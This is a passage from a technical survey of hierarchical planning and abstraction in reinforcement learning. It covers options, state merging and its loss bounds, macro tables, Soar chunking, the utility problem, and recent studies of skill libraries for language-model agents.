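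Keeping the primitive actions avoids this problem, but some choices then last only one step, and the guarantee of γ^10 no longer holds. Mann and colleagues proved that a few long options can still speed up planning if the agent can always reach a near-optimal long option within a few steps and the value estimates are too low rather than too high. In their bound, the remaining error shrinks about ten times as fast per round as with primitive actions alone if good ten-step options are available everywhere, but only about 2.8 times as fast if reaching one can take four steps. Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Scaling Up Approximate Value Iteration with Options*, had already reported faster convergence in experiments on an optimal replacement task and on inventory management.

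In the corridor, the speed of planning depends on the starting values. Suppose the planner has both the primitive actions and the doorway options, and starts with a value of 1 for every cell before the goal. In cell 0, the option to go right appears to be worth 0.9^10, or 0.35. A single step appears to be worth 0.9, because the next cell's value is also far too high. The planner takes the larger number, even though the option's estimate is more accurate, so the estimate for cell 0 falls by only 10% per round and needs 39 rounds to reach its correct value. With the same options and starting values of 0, it needs four.

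Mann and colleagues analyse the number of rounds rather than the total computing time. A planner that simulates options one primitive action at a time does ten times as much work for a ten-step option as for a single action, which could cancel out a tenfold reduction in rounds. Using options would still save time if fitting the function took most of the computation, or if there were far fewer options than primitive actions.

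### Repeated rooms with few exits

In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues work out when hierarchy reduces total computation. They divide the states of an MDP into regions. A region's *exit states* are the states outside it that the agent can enter directly from inside. One of their examples is a robot that collects rubbish in a building where many rooms are alike.

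Wen and colleagues' planner assigns a possible value to each exit of a room, finds the best policy inside the room for those values, and saves that policy as an option. For example, if one door has a high value, a robot collects rubbish on its way to that door. The planner repeats this for several sets of exit values, called *exit profiles*. It then plans for the whole building, using the options as actions and considering only the start and exit states.

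Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and M the number of states in the largest region, including its exits. Let K be the number of different kinds of region, E the total number of exit states and X the largest number of exit profiles for any kind. Leaving out constant factors, the computation needed is at most

- S² × A × M without the hierarchy
- X × M × (K × M² × A + E²) with it.

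Suppose a building has 100 identical rooms in a row, each with 100 cells and two doors, and the robot has four actions. Then S is 10,000, M is 102, K is 1 and E is about 200. If the robot can be sure which door it will leave by, two exit profiles are enough. The formulas give about 41 billion operations without the hierarchy and 17 million with it. If all 100 rooms were different, the hierarchical planner would need about 860 million. In this example, dividing the building into rooms reduces the work by a factor of nearly 50, and making the rooms identical reduces it by a further factor of about 50.

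Repetition also helps an agent that has to learn how the building works, because what it learns in one room applies to the others. Wen and colleagues bound the reward the agent loses while learning. If the agent plans optimally, the bound is proportional to M√K instead of S, which makes it about 100 times lower for this building.

All of this assumes that the planner already knows how to divide the states and which regions are equivalent. The formulas also assume that an agent following an optimal policy never returns to a state it has left, though Wen and colleagues say they could relax this assumption.

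The number of exit profiles can be a bigger obstacle. When the agent can choose its exit with certainty, one profile per exit is enough to find an optimal plan. When it can't, the general method is to try a grid of possible exit values, which grows exponentially with the number of exits per region. Suppose a task in the 100-room building lasts up to 1,000 steps on average, with a reward of at most 1 per step. To guarantee that the plan loses no more than 40 in total reward, the planner would need 100 million profiles for each kind of room, which would take far more computation than planning without the hierarchy. A few well-chosen profiles might work well in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

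It is hard to keep the number of exit states small in tasks other than moving through a building, because each exit state has to include everything that matters later. When the shopkeeper finishes "obtain premises", she might have any of ten addresses and any of ten amounts of money left, with or without permission to cook, so this single abstract step has 200 exit states.

### Building options from other options

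Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, build options out of other options. In the corridor, the options from cell 10 to cell 20 and from cell 20 to cell 30 each have a discounted transition of 0.9^10. Multiplying the two gives 0.9^20, the model of a single option from cell 10 to cell 30. The planner can use this new option without going through the 20 steps again.

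In general, if an agent runs one option and then another, the models combine as

R = R₁ + T₁R₂ and T = T₁T₂.

Here R₁ and R₂ list the expected reward from each starting state, and T₁ and T₂ are matrices with a row for each starting state and a column for each end state. We multiply R₂ by T₁ because the agent receives the second option's reward later and may start that option in any of several states.

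If a planner joins its longest options end to end, their length doubles every round, so ten rounds are enough to build an option that crosses 1,024 rooms. Silver and Ciosek describe an algorithm that works on several subgoals at once and can use the model of one option to build others as soon as that model is ready. They prove that the algorithm converges to the best option for every subgoal. They report that it solves path-planning problems and the Tower of Hanoi in a polynomial number of rounds, even when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, whereas ordinary value iteration takes time exponential in the size of the problem.

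But each round can take a lot of computation. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi has 59,049 arrangements, so a full transition matrix has about 3.5 billion entries, though most of them may be zero.

### What options can cost

The results above start with options or subgoals that someone has already chosen, but choosing them well can be hard. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of iterations.

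Even good options give the planner more to consider at each decision. A planner with ten primitive actions that looks four decisions ahead has 10,000 sequences to compare. Adding ten options raises this to 160,000. The options reduce the number of comparisons if they let the planner look only two decisions ahead, which leaves 400 sequences, but not if it still has to look four ahead.

Removing the primitive actions limits the number of choices but can make the best available plan worse. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a task where an agent had to cross an open area in small steps. The agent had seven options, each leading straight to a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the shortest possible route took 425.

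The agent can recover much of this loss by interrupting its options. At each step, it switches if choosing again has a higher value than continuing the current option. In the landmark task, this let the agent cut corners and reach the goal in 474 steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting this way never makes a policy worse, provided the agent has the correct values for its options. The comparison takes little extra computation because the planner has already calculated those values.

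*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-way trade-off between how well an agent behaves, how much experience it needs and how much computation it uses. A robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors doesn't have to learn the movements again, but the skill may fail on a door that sticks. If the robot runs each skill for longer, it saves computation by making fewer decisions, but it may react too late when something changes.

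Errors in the option models also multiply when a planner chains options. If each model overstates the discounted transition by 5%, a chain of four overstates it by 22%. A chain of 40 one-step models with the same error in each would overstate it by a factor of seven. Klissarov and colleagues count this smaller build-up of errors as an advantage of planning with options.

That comparison assumes the long models are as accurate as the short ones, which may be hard to achieve. A robot can learn how long it usually takes to cross a room by doing it thousands of times. But an agent that treats "win the election" as one option would have few completed attempts to learn from, and its opponents might change their tactics after each one.

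## Merging states and the loss of value it can cause

In the earlier example, "obtain premises" could end in 200 different states, because the shopkeeper might have any of ten addresses and ten amounts of money, with or without permission to cook. If all the addresses are equally good, and all that matters about the money is whether it covers the fitting-out, she can plan with four states instead. Merging states like this is called *state abstraction*.

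Abel (2019) gives the example of a thrown glass in *Abstraction and RL*. You probably can't predict how many pieces it will break into or where each will land, but you don't need to. A planner can safely ignore such details if they don't affect the rewards available or how the agent can get them.

In some problems, the planner can ignore almost all the detail. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) includes a test problem called Upworld, a grid in which the agent can move left, right or up and gets a reward only at the top. The agent's column never matters, so the planner can merge each row into one state. A grid with ten rows shrinks to ten states, even if it has a million columns, and the best plan for the small problem is also best for the large one.

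### What merged states must have in common

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares five rules for deciding which states to merge. Several use *action values*. The value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a particular policy. The *optimal* action value is the expected return when that policy is the best one. Each rule in the table allows at least as much merging as the one above it.

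| Merged states must agree on | What the planner keeps |
|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chance of moving to each merged state | An accurate model of the smaller problem |
| Action values under every policy | The value of every action under any policy |
| Optimal action values | The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| The best action and its value | A best policy and its value, but not how bad the other actions are |
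| The best action only | A best policy, though the planner may fail to find it |

The last rule can fail because the planner also needs to know which states are worth reaching. Suppose a shop would earn £100,000 in a busy city and £20,000 in a quiet one, where premises cost £10,000 less. Once the shopkeeper has premises, the best action in either city is to open the shop, so the last rule allows her to merge the two states. If she weights them equally, opening appears to be worth £60,000 in both. She then chooses the quiet city for its cheaper premises and ends up £70,000 worse off. After the merge she can still choose the busy city, but she can no longer tell that it is the better choice.

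States that agree under the first rule are *bisimilar*. A *homomorphism* also matches different actions. In a building with two mirror-image wings, turning left in one wing corresponds to turning right in the other, so a planner that swaps left and right has to solve only one wing. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) developed a general framework for MDPs based on such matches.

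All five rules depend on the rewards, so merging two states can be safe for one task and harmful for another. The shopkeeper can ignore whether she has permission to cook if she wants to sell books, but not if she wants to open a café. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions whose guarantees hold over a distribution of tasks. An agent that takes up a very different task may still need to separate states it had merged.

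### Merging states that are only similar

In practice, two states are rarely exactly alike. Abel and colleagues also point out that finding exact matches often requires working out the best behaviour first, which defeats the purpose. They therefore studied what happens when a planner merges states that differ by at most a small number ε (epsilon). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ). The loss is the difference in value between the best policy for the original problem and the policy the planner gets by solving the merged one. They bounded it for four kinds of similarity:

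- *Optimal action values:* if these differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ)².
- *Models:* if the rewards, and the chances of moving to each merged state, differ by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε(1 + γ(S − 1))/(1−γ)³, where S is the number of original states.
- *Shares of the total action value:* here the planner compares each action's value as a fraction of the total for that state. With A actions, the loss is at most 2ε(A/(1−γ) + k)/(1−γ)², if the totals differ by at most kε.
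- *Boltzmann shares:* this rule replaces each value Q with e^Q before taking the fraction. The bound is the same except that k becomes k + εk, but the proof approximates e^Q by 1 + Q, which is accurate only when Q is small.

The proof of the first bound has three steps. Take γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 as an example.

1. The planner gives each merged state the average of the original states' action values, which introduces an error of up to ε. It uses those values to calculate others, so the errors can add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1−γ). In the example, this is 0.1.
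2. The planner might overrate a poor action by this amount and underrate the best action by the same amount. The action it chooses can therefore be worse than the best by up to 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2.
3. The agent could make such a mistake at every step. Adding up the discounted losses gives 2ε/(1−γ)², or 20. The most any policy could earn is 100.

The factor 1/(1−γ)² is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and a million at γ = 0.999. Some of that growth only reflects the larger rewards available over a longer horizon, but the states still have to be much more alike for the bound to be of any use:

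| γ | Largest possible value | Bound on the loss | Bound is uninformative from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | ε = 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | ε = 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000,000ε | ε = 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.999, the planner can merge two states under this guarantee only if their action values differ by less than 0.0005 on a scale that runs to 1,000. The bound for similar models is even stricter. For the earlier building with 10,000 cells, at γ = 0.99, it is informative only if ε is below about five billionths.

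The actual loss can be far smaller, because it would reach the bound only if every error were in the wrong direction and the planner made a damaging mistake at every step. The second step of the proof implies that if the best action in every state beats the others by more than 2ε/(1−γ), the planner always chooses it and loses nothing. In the example, a lead of just over 0.2 would reduce the loss from a possible 20 to zero.

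Abel and colleagues tested merging on five small problems with γ = 0.95. The first bound becomes uninformative at ε = 0.025 for this γ, but they set ε as high as 0.5 in some of the problems. They report that merging made the problems smaller with a bounded loss of value. However, they built each abstraction by first solving the full problem, so the experiments show how much a planner could merge but not how it could find out which states to merge.

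### A rare clause in a contract

A longer horizon sometimes makes a small difference decisive. Suppose a supplier offers the shopkeeper a new contract every week. She earns 1 if she signs and 0.9 if she declines and buys at the market. But one contract in 1,000 contains a clause that bankrupts her at once if she signs, so she earns nothing that week or afterwards.

She could spot the clause by reading the contract. But if her state abstraction merges all contracts into "contract offered", she has to sign all of them or decline all of them. The table gives the expected return for each policy:

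| γ | Reads each contract | Signs every contract | Declines every contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 900 |

At γ = 0.9, she loses about 1% of the value by merging the contracts. At γ = 0.999, which gives an effective horizon of about 19 years, she loses at least 10%, and half if she keeps signing. She may well keep signing if she estimates the risk from experience, because there is an 82% chance that none of her first 200 contracts contains the clause. A rival who knew that she ignored the wording could also make the clause much more common.

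A planner that compared optimal action values would keep the two kinds of contract separate, because at γ = 0.999 signing one is worth about 1,000 and signing the other is worth nothing. A planner that compared models would also separate them, because only one leads to bankruptcy.

The difference is harder to notice when it lies in a small probability. Suppose the shopkeeper must pick one supplier permanently, can't decline contracts and can't spot the clause in advance. Supplier A never uses the clause. Supplier B uses it in one contract in 1,000 but offers a tiny welcome discount. The rewards and next-week probabilities for the two suppliers differ by only 0.001. A planner that merges states with models this similar will choose B for the discount and lose about 9 out of 100 in value at γ = 0.99, and about 500 out of 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

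Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, make use of a bound by Ravindran and Barto that fits this example closely. Let ε_r be the largest difference between the reward in a state and the average reward in its merged state, and let ε_p be the corresponding total difference in transition probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

2/(1−γ) × (ε_r + γε_p/(2(1−γ))).

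If the planner weights the two suppliers equally, ε_r is 0.0005 and ε_p is 0.001. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 10, close to the actual loss of 9. So a planner can't assume that a worst-case bound greatly overstates the loss, even though such bounds often do.

The example also shows why it is hard to choose a rule for merging. A planner can compare rewards and next-step probabilities without solving the whole problem, but over a long horizon it can't safely ignore small differences in them. Optimal action values account for long-term consequences, but computing them exactly means solving the problem the abstraction was supposed to simplify.

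### Choosing options to go with merged states

So far, the agent has had to take the same primitive action in every state it merges. That is very restrictive if a merged state covers a whole room, because the way to the door depends on where the agent is standing. Abel and colleagues avoid this restriction by pairing merged states with options. Each option can start anywhere in one merged state and stops when the agent leaves it. The planner chooses an option based only on which room the agent is in, while the option's policy uses the agent's exact position.

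They asked which options keep a near-optimal policy *expressible*, meaning that the agent can produce one by choosing a single option for each merged state. It is sufficient for every merged state to have an option that is nearly as good as acting optimally until the agent leaves. If following that option and then acting optimally loses at most ε in value from any starting point in the merged state, the best expressible policy loses at most ε/(1−γ) overall. They also prove a partial converse. If the best expressible policy loses at most η, at least one available option from every original state comes within η of acting optimally until the agent leaves.

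This bound has only one factor of 1/(1−γ), so at γ = 0.99 it is 100ε, compared with 20,000ε for the earlier bound. But it covers only the loss of the best policy the options allow, which the planner may not find. The earlier bound also covers the planner's mistakes in choosing a policy.

If ε doesn't grow with the length of the options, longer options reduce the bound further because the agent makes fewer decisions. The proof adds a loss of ε each time the agent starts an option, and allows for options that last only one step. If every option lasts at least ten steps, the same sum gives ε/(1−γ^10), which is about 10.5ε at γ = 0.99.

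The other three sufficient conditions compare the options' models, their chances of ending in a given state after a given number of steps, or the errors in Ravindran and Barto's bound. None of the four bounds includes a separate term for how well the states were merged. A planner could even merge the entire world into one state and lose nothing, if it had an option that followed the optimal policy forever. Planning would then be trivial, but supplying that option would require solving the problem first.

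Abel and colleagues tested their approach on a grid of four rooms, with each room merged into one state. They used dynamic programming to construct options that met the first condition, and gave them to a standard learning algorithm. The algorithm found a near-optimal policy with only 100 samples when it had one such option per room, but failed even with a million samples when the options were chosen randomly. Adding more good options made the results worse for a given number of samples, because the algorithm had more choices to explore.

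### Several levels of merging

A planner can repeat the process by merging rooms into floors and floors into buildings, with options at each level that use those of the level below. Abel and colleagues assume that moving a policy up or down one level changes its estimated value by at most κ (kappa), and that each level can express a policy whose value is within ℓ of the best one at the level below. They show that, with n levels, the best policy the top level can express then loses at most n(κ + ℓ), so the bound grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

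The earlier 4,096-step plan needed six levels. If κ and ℓ were each 0.5 and the largest possible value were 100, the loss would be at most 6. This is encouraging for long plans, since even they need few levels. However, κ and ℓ are differences in long-run value, so they may grow with the horizon. Abel and colleagues strongly suspect that suitable abstractions can satisfy both assumptions, but they don't prove it or explain how to find such abstractions.

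Other researchers start from a given set of options, or skills, and look for a way to represent states that suits them. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) describes a method that learns which features of the world a planner must track to use the skills well. These features can vary continuously, like a robot's position, so the planner doesn't have to sort every situation into a fixed list of merged states.

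Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, considers agents whose latest observation doesn't tell them everything they need to know. Such an agent may need its whole history, but no history occurs twice, so it has to treat some histories as alike to learn from experience. Majeed shows that agents with suitable abstractions can act optimally in a very wide range of environments, including many where the latest observation isn't enough. He assumes access to these abstractions and treats methods for learning them separately.

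## Macros, chunking and growing libraries of skills

A planner that has solved a problem can store the solution and reuse it. The simplest way is to store it as a macro, which the planner can then treat as a single action. A shopkeeper who has opened one shop can treat "apply for a licence" as one step next time, without working out again which form comes first.

### Long plans from short descriptions

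A macro can contain other macros. Suppose the first macro consists of two primitive actions, the second calls the first twice, the third calls the second twice, and so on. The 20th macro then stands for 2^20 actions, over a million, but the planner stores only 20 definitions of two symbols each. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi has almost this form, because it moves the smaller stack twice.

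Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, study plans written as a set of macros that never call themselves, with one top macro that expands into the whole plan. A planner can look up any action in such a plan without writing the plan out. For example, suppose a plan has 1,048,576 actions and each macro splits into two equal halves. The first half of the top macro covers actions 1 to 524,288, so action 700,000 is number 175,712 in the second half. The planner finds it after 20 such steps. It can also check quickly that the plan works, because it calculates each macro's conditions and effects once and reuses them wherever the macro occurs.

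Bäckström and colleagues cite work by Giménez and Jonsson on classes of planning problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. For these problems, a planner can always produce a macro version of the solution in polynomial time, even when writing out every action would take exponential time.

But very few long plans are this repetitive. With ten primitive actions and 20 macros, each of the 40 symbols in the macro definitions has at most 30 possible values, so the macros can describe at most about 10^59 different plans, while there are 10^1,048,576 sequences of 2^20 actions. Bäckström and colleagues also prove that some plans have no short macro description even though a small program can quickly compute any action in them. Macros therefore let a bounded planner plan very far ahead only if some good plan consists largely of repeated parts.

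### Macro tables for Rubik's Cube

Each of Korf's macros for Rubik's Cube puts one more piece in place. It may disturb the pieces already placed, but it restores them by the end.

He arranged the macros in a table. For the 2×2×2 cube, we can treat one corner as fixed and place the other seven in a set order. The table has a column for each of the seven, with a macro for every position and orientation that corner could be in. The planner finds the first corner and runs the macro that moves it to its solved position. It then does the same for the second corner, using a macro that leaves the first in place, and continues through the remaining corners without having to search.

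The first corner can be in seven positions and three orientations, which makes 21 cases. The next five have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 cases, and the last corner is then correct. For each of the first six corners, one case is already solved and needs no macro, so the table contains 20 + 17 + 14 + 11 + 8 + 5 = 75 macros. It can solve 3,674,160 arrangements, the product of the case counts. The same calculation for the 3×3×3 cube gives 238 macros for about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements.

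The table works because the effect of a move on one piece depends only on where that piece is. Korf called this property *operator decomposability*. Opening a shop lacks this property, because the effect of applying for a licence depends on what the lease allows. A table for the shop would need separate entries for combinations of circumstances, and the number of combinations is found by multiplying the numbers of possibilities for each circumstance rather than adding them.

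### Chunking in Soar

Korf's program learned its macros before it solved any problems. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell built a system called Soar that learns while it solves problems. Soar's knowledge consists of if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar makes that decision a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then stores the answer as a new rule, which is called *chunking*. The "if" part of the rule contains only the features of the situation that Soar used to reach the answer.

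Suppose the shopkeeper has to choose between two letting agents and works out that one of them has no premises with a kitchen. The chunk would be "if the shop needs a kitchen and an agent has no premises with one, don't phone that agent". It leaves out the city and the date, so she can reuse it elsewhere.

By 1986 Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell had shown that Soar could use chunking to learn rules for guiding search in puzzles and in a task from an expert system, a program that imitates a human specialist. They also showed that it could learn macros this way. Wherever a chunk applied, Soar no longer had to search.

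### The utility problem

Like options, stored solutions can make a planner slower, because they add to its choices at every step. Steven Minton studied this in the 1980s, and it became known as the *utility problem*.

Suppose a planner has ten actions and needs a 12-step plan, so there are 10^12 possible sequences. After it stores ten macros, it has 20 choices at each step. If the macros shorten the plan to four steps, there are only 20^4 = 160,000 sequences. If they shorten it only to ten steps, there are 20^10, or about 10^13, ten times as many as without macros. The macros reduce the search only if they shorten the plan to nine steps or fewer.

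A larger library has to shorten the plan even more:

| Macros stored | Choices at each step | Plan length at which the planner breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 9.2 |
| 90 | 100 | 6 |
| 990 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 9,990 | 10,000 | 3 |

Minton proposed keeping a learned rule only if its utility is positive. He defined utility as the average time the rule saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies, minus the average time spent checking whether it applies. Suppose a rule saves ten seconds but applies at only one decision in 1,000. It saves an average of 0.01 seconds per decision, so if checking it takes 0.02 seconds, the rule slows the planner down.

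Planners can often avoid the problem by keeping only the more useful macros. *Improving AI Planning and Search with Automatic Abstraction* (Botea, 2006) describes methods that automatically extract macros from a domain, rank them and discard the less useful ones. In domains where the program could infer the necessary structure, it was orders of magnitude faster than FF, the classical planner that Alford used in his tests. Botea's planner, Macro-FF, also came first in three of the seven domains it entered at an international planning competition.

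### From macros to libraries of programs

A stored program is more flexible than a macro, which always performs the same actions, because its actions can vary with its inputs and the situation. DreamCoder (Kevin Ellis and colleagues, 2021) learns a library of such programs. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) describe its two alternating phases in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*. In the "wake" phase, DreamCoder uses a neural network to guide its search for programs that solve a set of tasks. In the "sleep" phase, it looks for fragments that recur in those programs and adds them to the library as new functions, which later functions can use.

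DreamCoder chooses what to store by *compression*, which means minimising the combined length of the library and the programs. Suppose ten programs contain the same fragment of 12 symbols. Storing the fragment once in the library and referring to it with one symbol in each program reduces the total from 120 symbols to 22. If the fragment occurred only once, storing it would increase the total from 12 symbols to 13, so it would stay out of the library. Compression therefore favours functions that the system has already used more than once, which gives some protection against the utility problem.

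Voyager (2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft, used a language model to build a library of skills. The model wrote short programs to play the game, for example to craft a tool or fight a monster, and Voyager stored each program that worked with a description in words. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the programs with the most similar descriptions, and the model could call them in the next program. Voyager's developers reported that it progressed further than earlier agents and that, without its library, it tended to stall in the later stages of the game.

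### Libraries that systems hardly reuse

Other systems applied the same idea to mathematics and reported better results. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two of these systems reused what they had stored.

The first, LEGO-Prover, turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that a computer can verify, and stores lemmas for later use. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were inputs to the final step of a successful proof. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in more. The second system, TroVE, writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 questions, it kept 15 functions and reused two of them, in a total of three correct solutions.

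They also ran both systems without reuse. In a test with 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer when it could no longer share lemmas between problems. TroVE did better without its library in three of the four subjects tested, with a statistically significant improvement in two. They suggested that the systems had gained mainly from correcting their own mistakes and from choosing the most common answer among several attempts.

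Later work points to a simpler explanation: the systems used more computation than the methods they were compared with. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) estimated that each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method without a library, and about 14 times as much with a newer reasoning model. At equal computation, LEGO-Prover did no better than the simpler method. With the model they tested most fully, it solved 17.5% of the problems, while the simpler method solved 35.9%. This time they found no lemma that appeared word for word in more than one solution, and no sign that LEGO-Prover reused lemmas in modified form.

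Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did the same for TroVE. Its developers had reported that it solved 20% of the problems, compared with 12% for the same language model without a library. Given as many attempts as TroVE, the model alone solved 24%. Correcting an error in how TroVE selected its answers raised its score to 25%, but the one-percentage-point difference was not significant.

These results show that a better score doesn't prove that a library is useful, but they leave open whether language models can build useful ones. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematics problems were too varied for reuse to help, and that Python's standard libraries already contained most of what the problems had in common.

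### Tasks that repeat

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) presents 126 tasks where reuse should help, because each requires the same kind of work on several items, such as analysing the history of five software projects. Each agent is a language model that can call tools, for example to fetch data from a website. It can save a successful series of calls as a program, which the paper calls a skill, and run it on the next item.

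With saved skills, GPT-5.2 completed 114 tasks instead of 109. On tasks it completed both with and without them, saved skills reduced its use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, by 79%. Unlike the mathematics systems, it improved without using more computation. But the tasks were designed to contain repeated parts, so the saving on ordinary work could be much smaller.

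Chen and colleagues also found that skills built from other skills were often less reliable than a shallow library of well-tested ones, because errors spread from one level to the next. This is a serious problem for reaching a million actions with 20 levels of macros. Suppose each tool call independently works 99.9% of the time. A skill with ten levels, each calling the one below twice, makes 1,024 calls and succeeds about 36% of the time. An 11th level reduces this to 13%. To go much deeper, an agent would have to check the result at each level and correct any errors before continuing.

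### Skills written by people and by models

Many current agents can also use skills in the form of written instructions, sometimes with programs and reference material attached. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks in areas such as science, finance and software engineering, using various combinations of language models and *harnesses*, the software that lets a model use tools and files. Skills that people had written and selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. However, the benchmark excluded candidate tasks where skills made no measurable difference, so the gain on typical tasks is probably smaller.

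In three of the model and harness combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before starting each task. Their success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills, while human-written skills raised them by 18 to 25 points. The agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written, or the skills contained errors stated as fact. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task.

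Agents usually do better with skills drawn from experience. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had six models attempt a set of tasks. Another model, or sometimes the same one, then turned the record of successes and failures into a skill, which the model that had attempted the tasks used on new ones of the same type. The skill improved performance in 75% of the combinations they tested and hurt it in 25%. On simulated household tasks, which require planning over many steps, it hurt performance in 47%. The best model at performing a task was not always the best at writing a skill for it. On spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4 scored highest without skills, but the skills it wrote helped the least on average.

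Huang and colleagues compared each model with and without the skill. Gathering experience and writing the skill took extra computation, but they did not give the model without the skill more attempts to make up for it. Their results are therefore good evidence that models can learn useful skills from their own work, but not that learning skills is the best use of the computation.

### Choosing from a large library

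Language-model agents also face a version of the utility problem, because recognising which skill fits the task becomes harder as the library grows. A larger library doesn't multiply their search as it does for a classical planner, since they don't try every sequence of skills.

Agents can do worse with more skills, even when the total is small. In *SkillsBench*, agents gained 18 or 19 percentage points on tasks that came with one to three skills, but only about 10 on tasks with four or more. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports that agents usually chose the right skill when it was the only one installed, but did worse when the library contained ten. Adding more, up to 30, made little further difference. Most failures with larger libraries occurred because the agent used no skill.

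*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that accuracy stayed high up to a certain size and then dropped sharply, especially when the skills resembled one another. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested a library of 79,141 skills and found that a larger library made it harder to find everything a task needed, though the average search time barely changed. The difficulty at that scale seems to be accuracy rather than computing time.

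It is still uncertain how much of the benefit of good skills remains when agents have to find them. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) have designed an experiment to measure this but have not yet published results. The experiment compares agents that have no skills, agents given the right skill and agents that must choose from a library.

Hierarchy can help an agent choose a skill. An agent with 1,000 skills can sort them into ten groups, each containing ten smaller groups of ten skills, and then make three choices from ten instead of one from 1,000. Li found that choosing in stages helped when a single choice from the whole library had become unreliable. But if each of the three choices is right 90% of the time and the agent can't go back, it reaches the right skill only 73% of the time. *SkillGATE* (2026) reports this kind of failure. As its library grew from 1,000 to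 26,262 skills, a method that only worked down through the groups became 38 percentage points less likely to rank the right skill first, while the drop was only 10 points for a method that simply compared descriptions. The method with the smallest drop combined the groups with links between related skills, which let it recover after choosing the wrong group.

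## What it costs to find good abstractions

The savings in planning described so far assume that the planner already has a good hierarchy. Producing one takes computation, experience or human effort. If producing the hierarchy takes as much work as it saves, it only moves the difficulty from planning to learning.

### The best options are hard to find

*Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* proves that two problems are NP-hard, even if every action has only one outcome. The first is to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a fixed number of rounds. The second is to choose a fixed number of options to add so that value iteration finishes in as few rounds as possible.

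The proofs use *point options*, which start in one particular state and end in another. Without some restriction, the first problem would be trivial, because a single option could solve the whole task.

The proof relies on *set cover*, an NP-hard problem where the aim is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. Suppose several villages each have roads to a few nearby towns, and every town is two steps from the capital. The planner must compute the correct value of every village in two rounds of value iteration, but the villages are three steps from the capital. An option that goes straight from a town to the capital gives that town the correct value in the first round and its neighbouring villages the correct value in the second. To use as few options as possible, the planner has to find the smallest group of towns that together neighbour every village,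 which is a set cover problem.

Accepting a slightly larger set makes the first problem easier only in some cases. If every action has one outcome, an algorithm in the paper runs in polynomial time and finds a set at most about log n times as large as the smallest, where n is the size of the problem. No polynomial-time algorithm can do much better unless P = NP. If outcomes are uncertain, then under a standard assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than n, which the planner could get by keeping every candidate option.

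The second problem is easier to approximate. If every action has one outcome, the paper's algorithm for choosing k options exceeds the smallest possible number of rounds by a factor that grows like log* k. Here, log* k is the number of times we have to take the logarithm, starting from k, to reach 1. In base 2, it is only 4 for 65,536 options.

However, both algorithms take more computation than solving the original task, so they are no use to a planner that has only one task to solve. The paper also assumes that the planner is given an accurate model of each option. It recommends the algorithms mainly as a standard for judging quicker methods.

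The results don't establish how hard it is to find good options. A set of options is useful if it saves more computation than it requires, even if it isn't the smallest possible set. In the blocks world, similarly, finding a reasonable plan is easier than finding the shortest one. In the paper's experiments on a grid of four rooms, options that started at or near doorways performed close to the optimum, especially when the planner could add only a few. This comparison somewhat favours the doorways, because the researchers used the best subset of four such options.

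Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2003 that merging states into the smallest abstraction with a limited loss of value is NP-hard. But *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* identifies a class, *transitive* abstractions, for which a program can compute the best one efficiently. In this class, if the merging rule matches state A with B and B with C, it also matches A with C.

### Repaying the cost over many tasks

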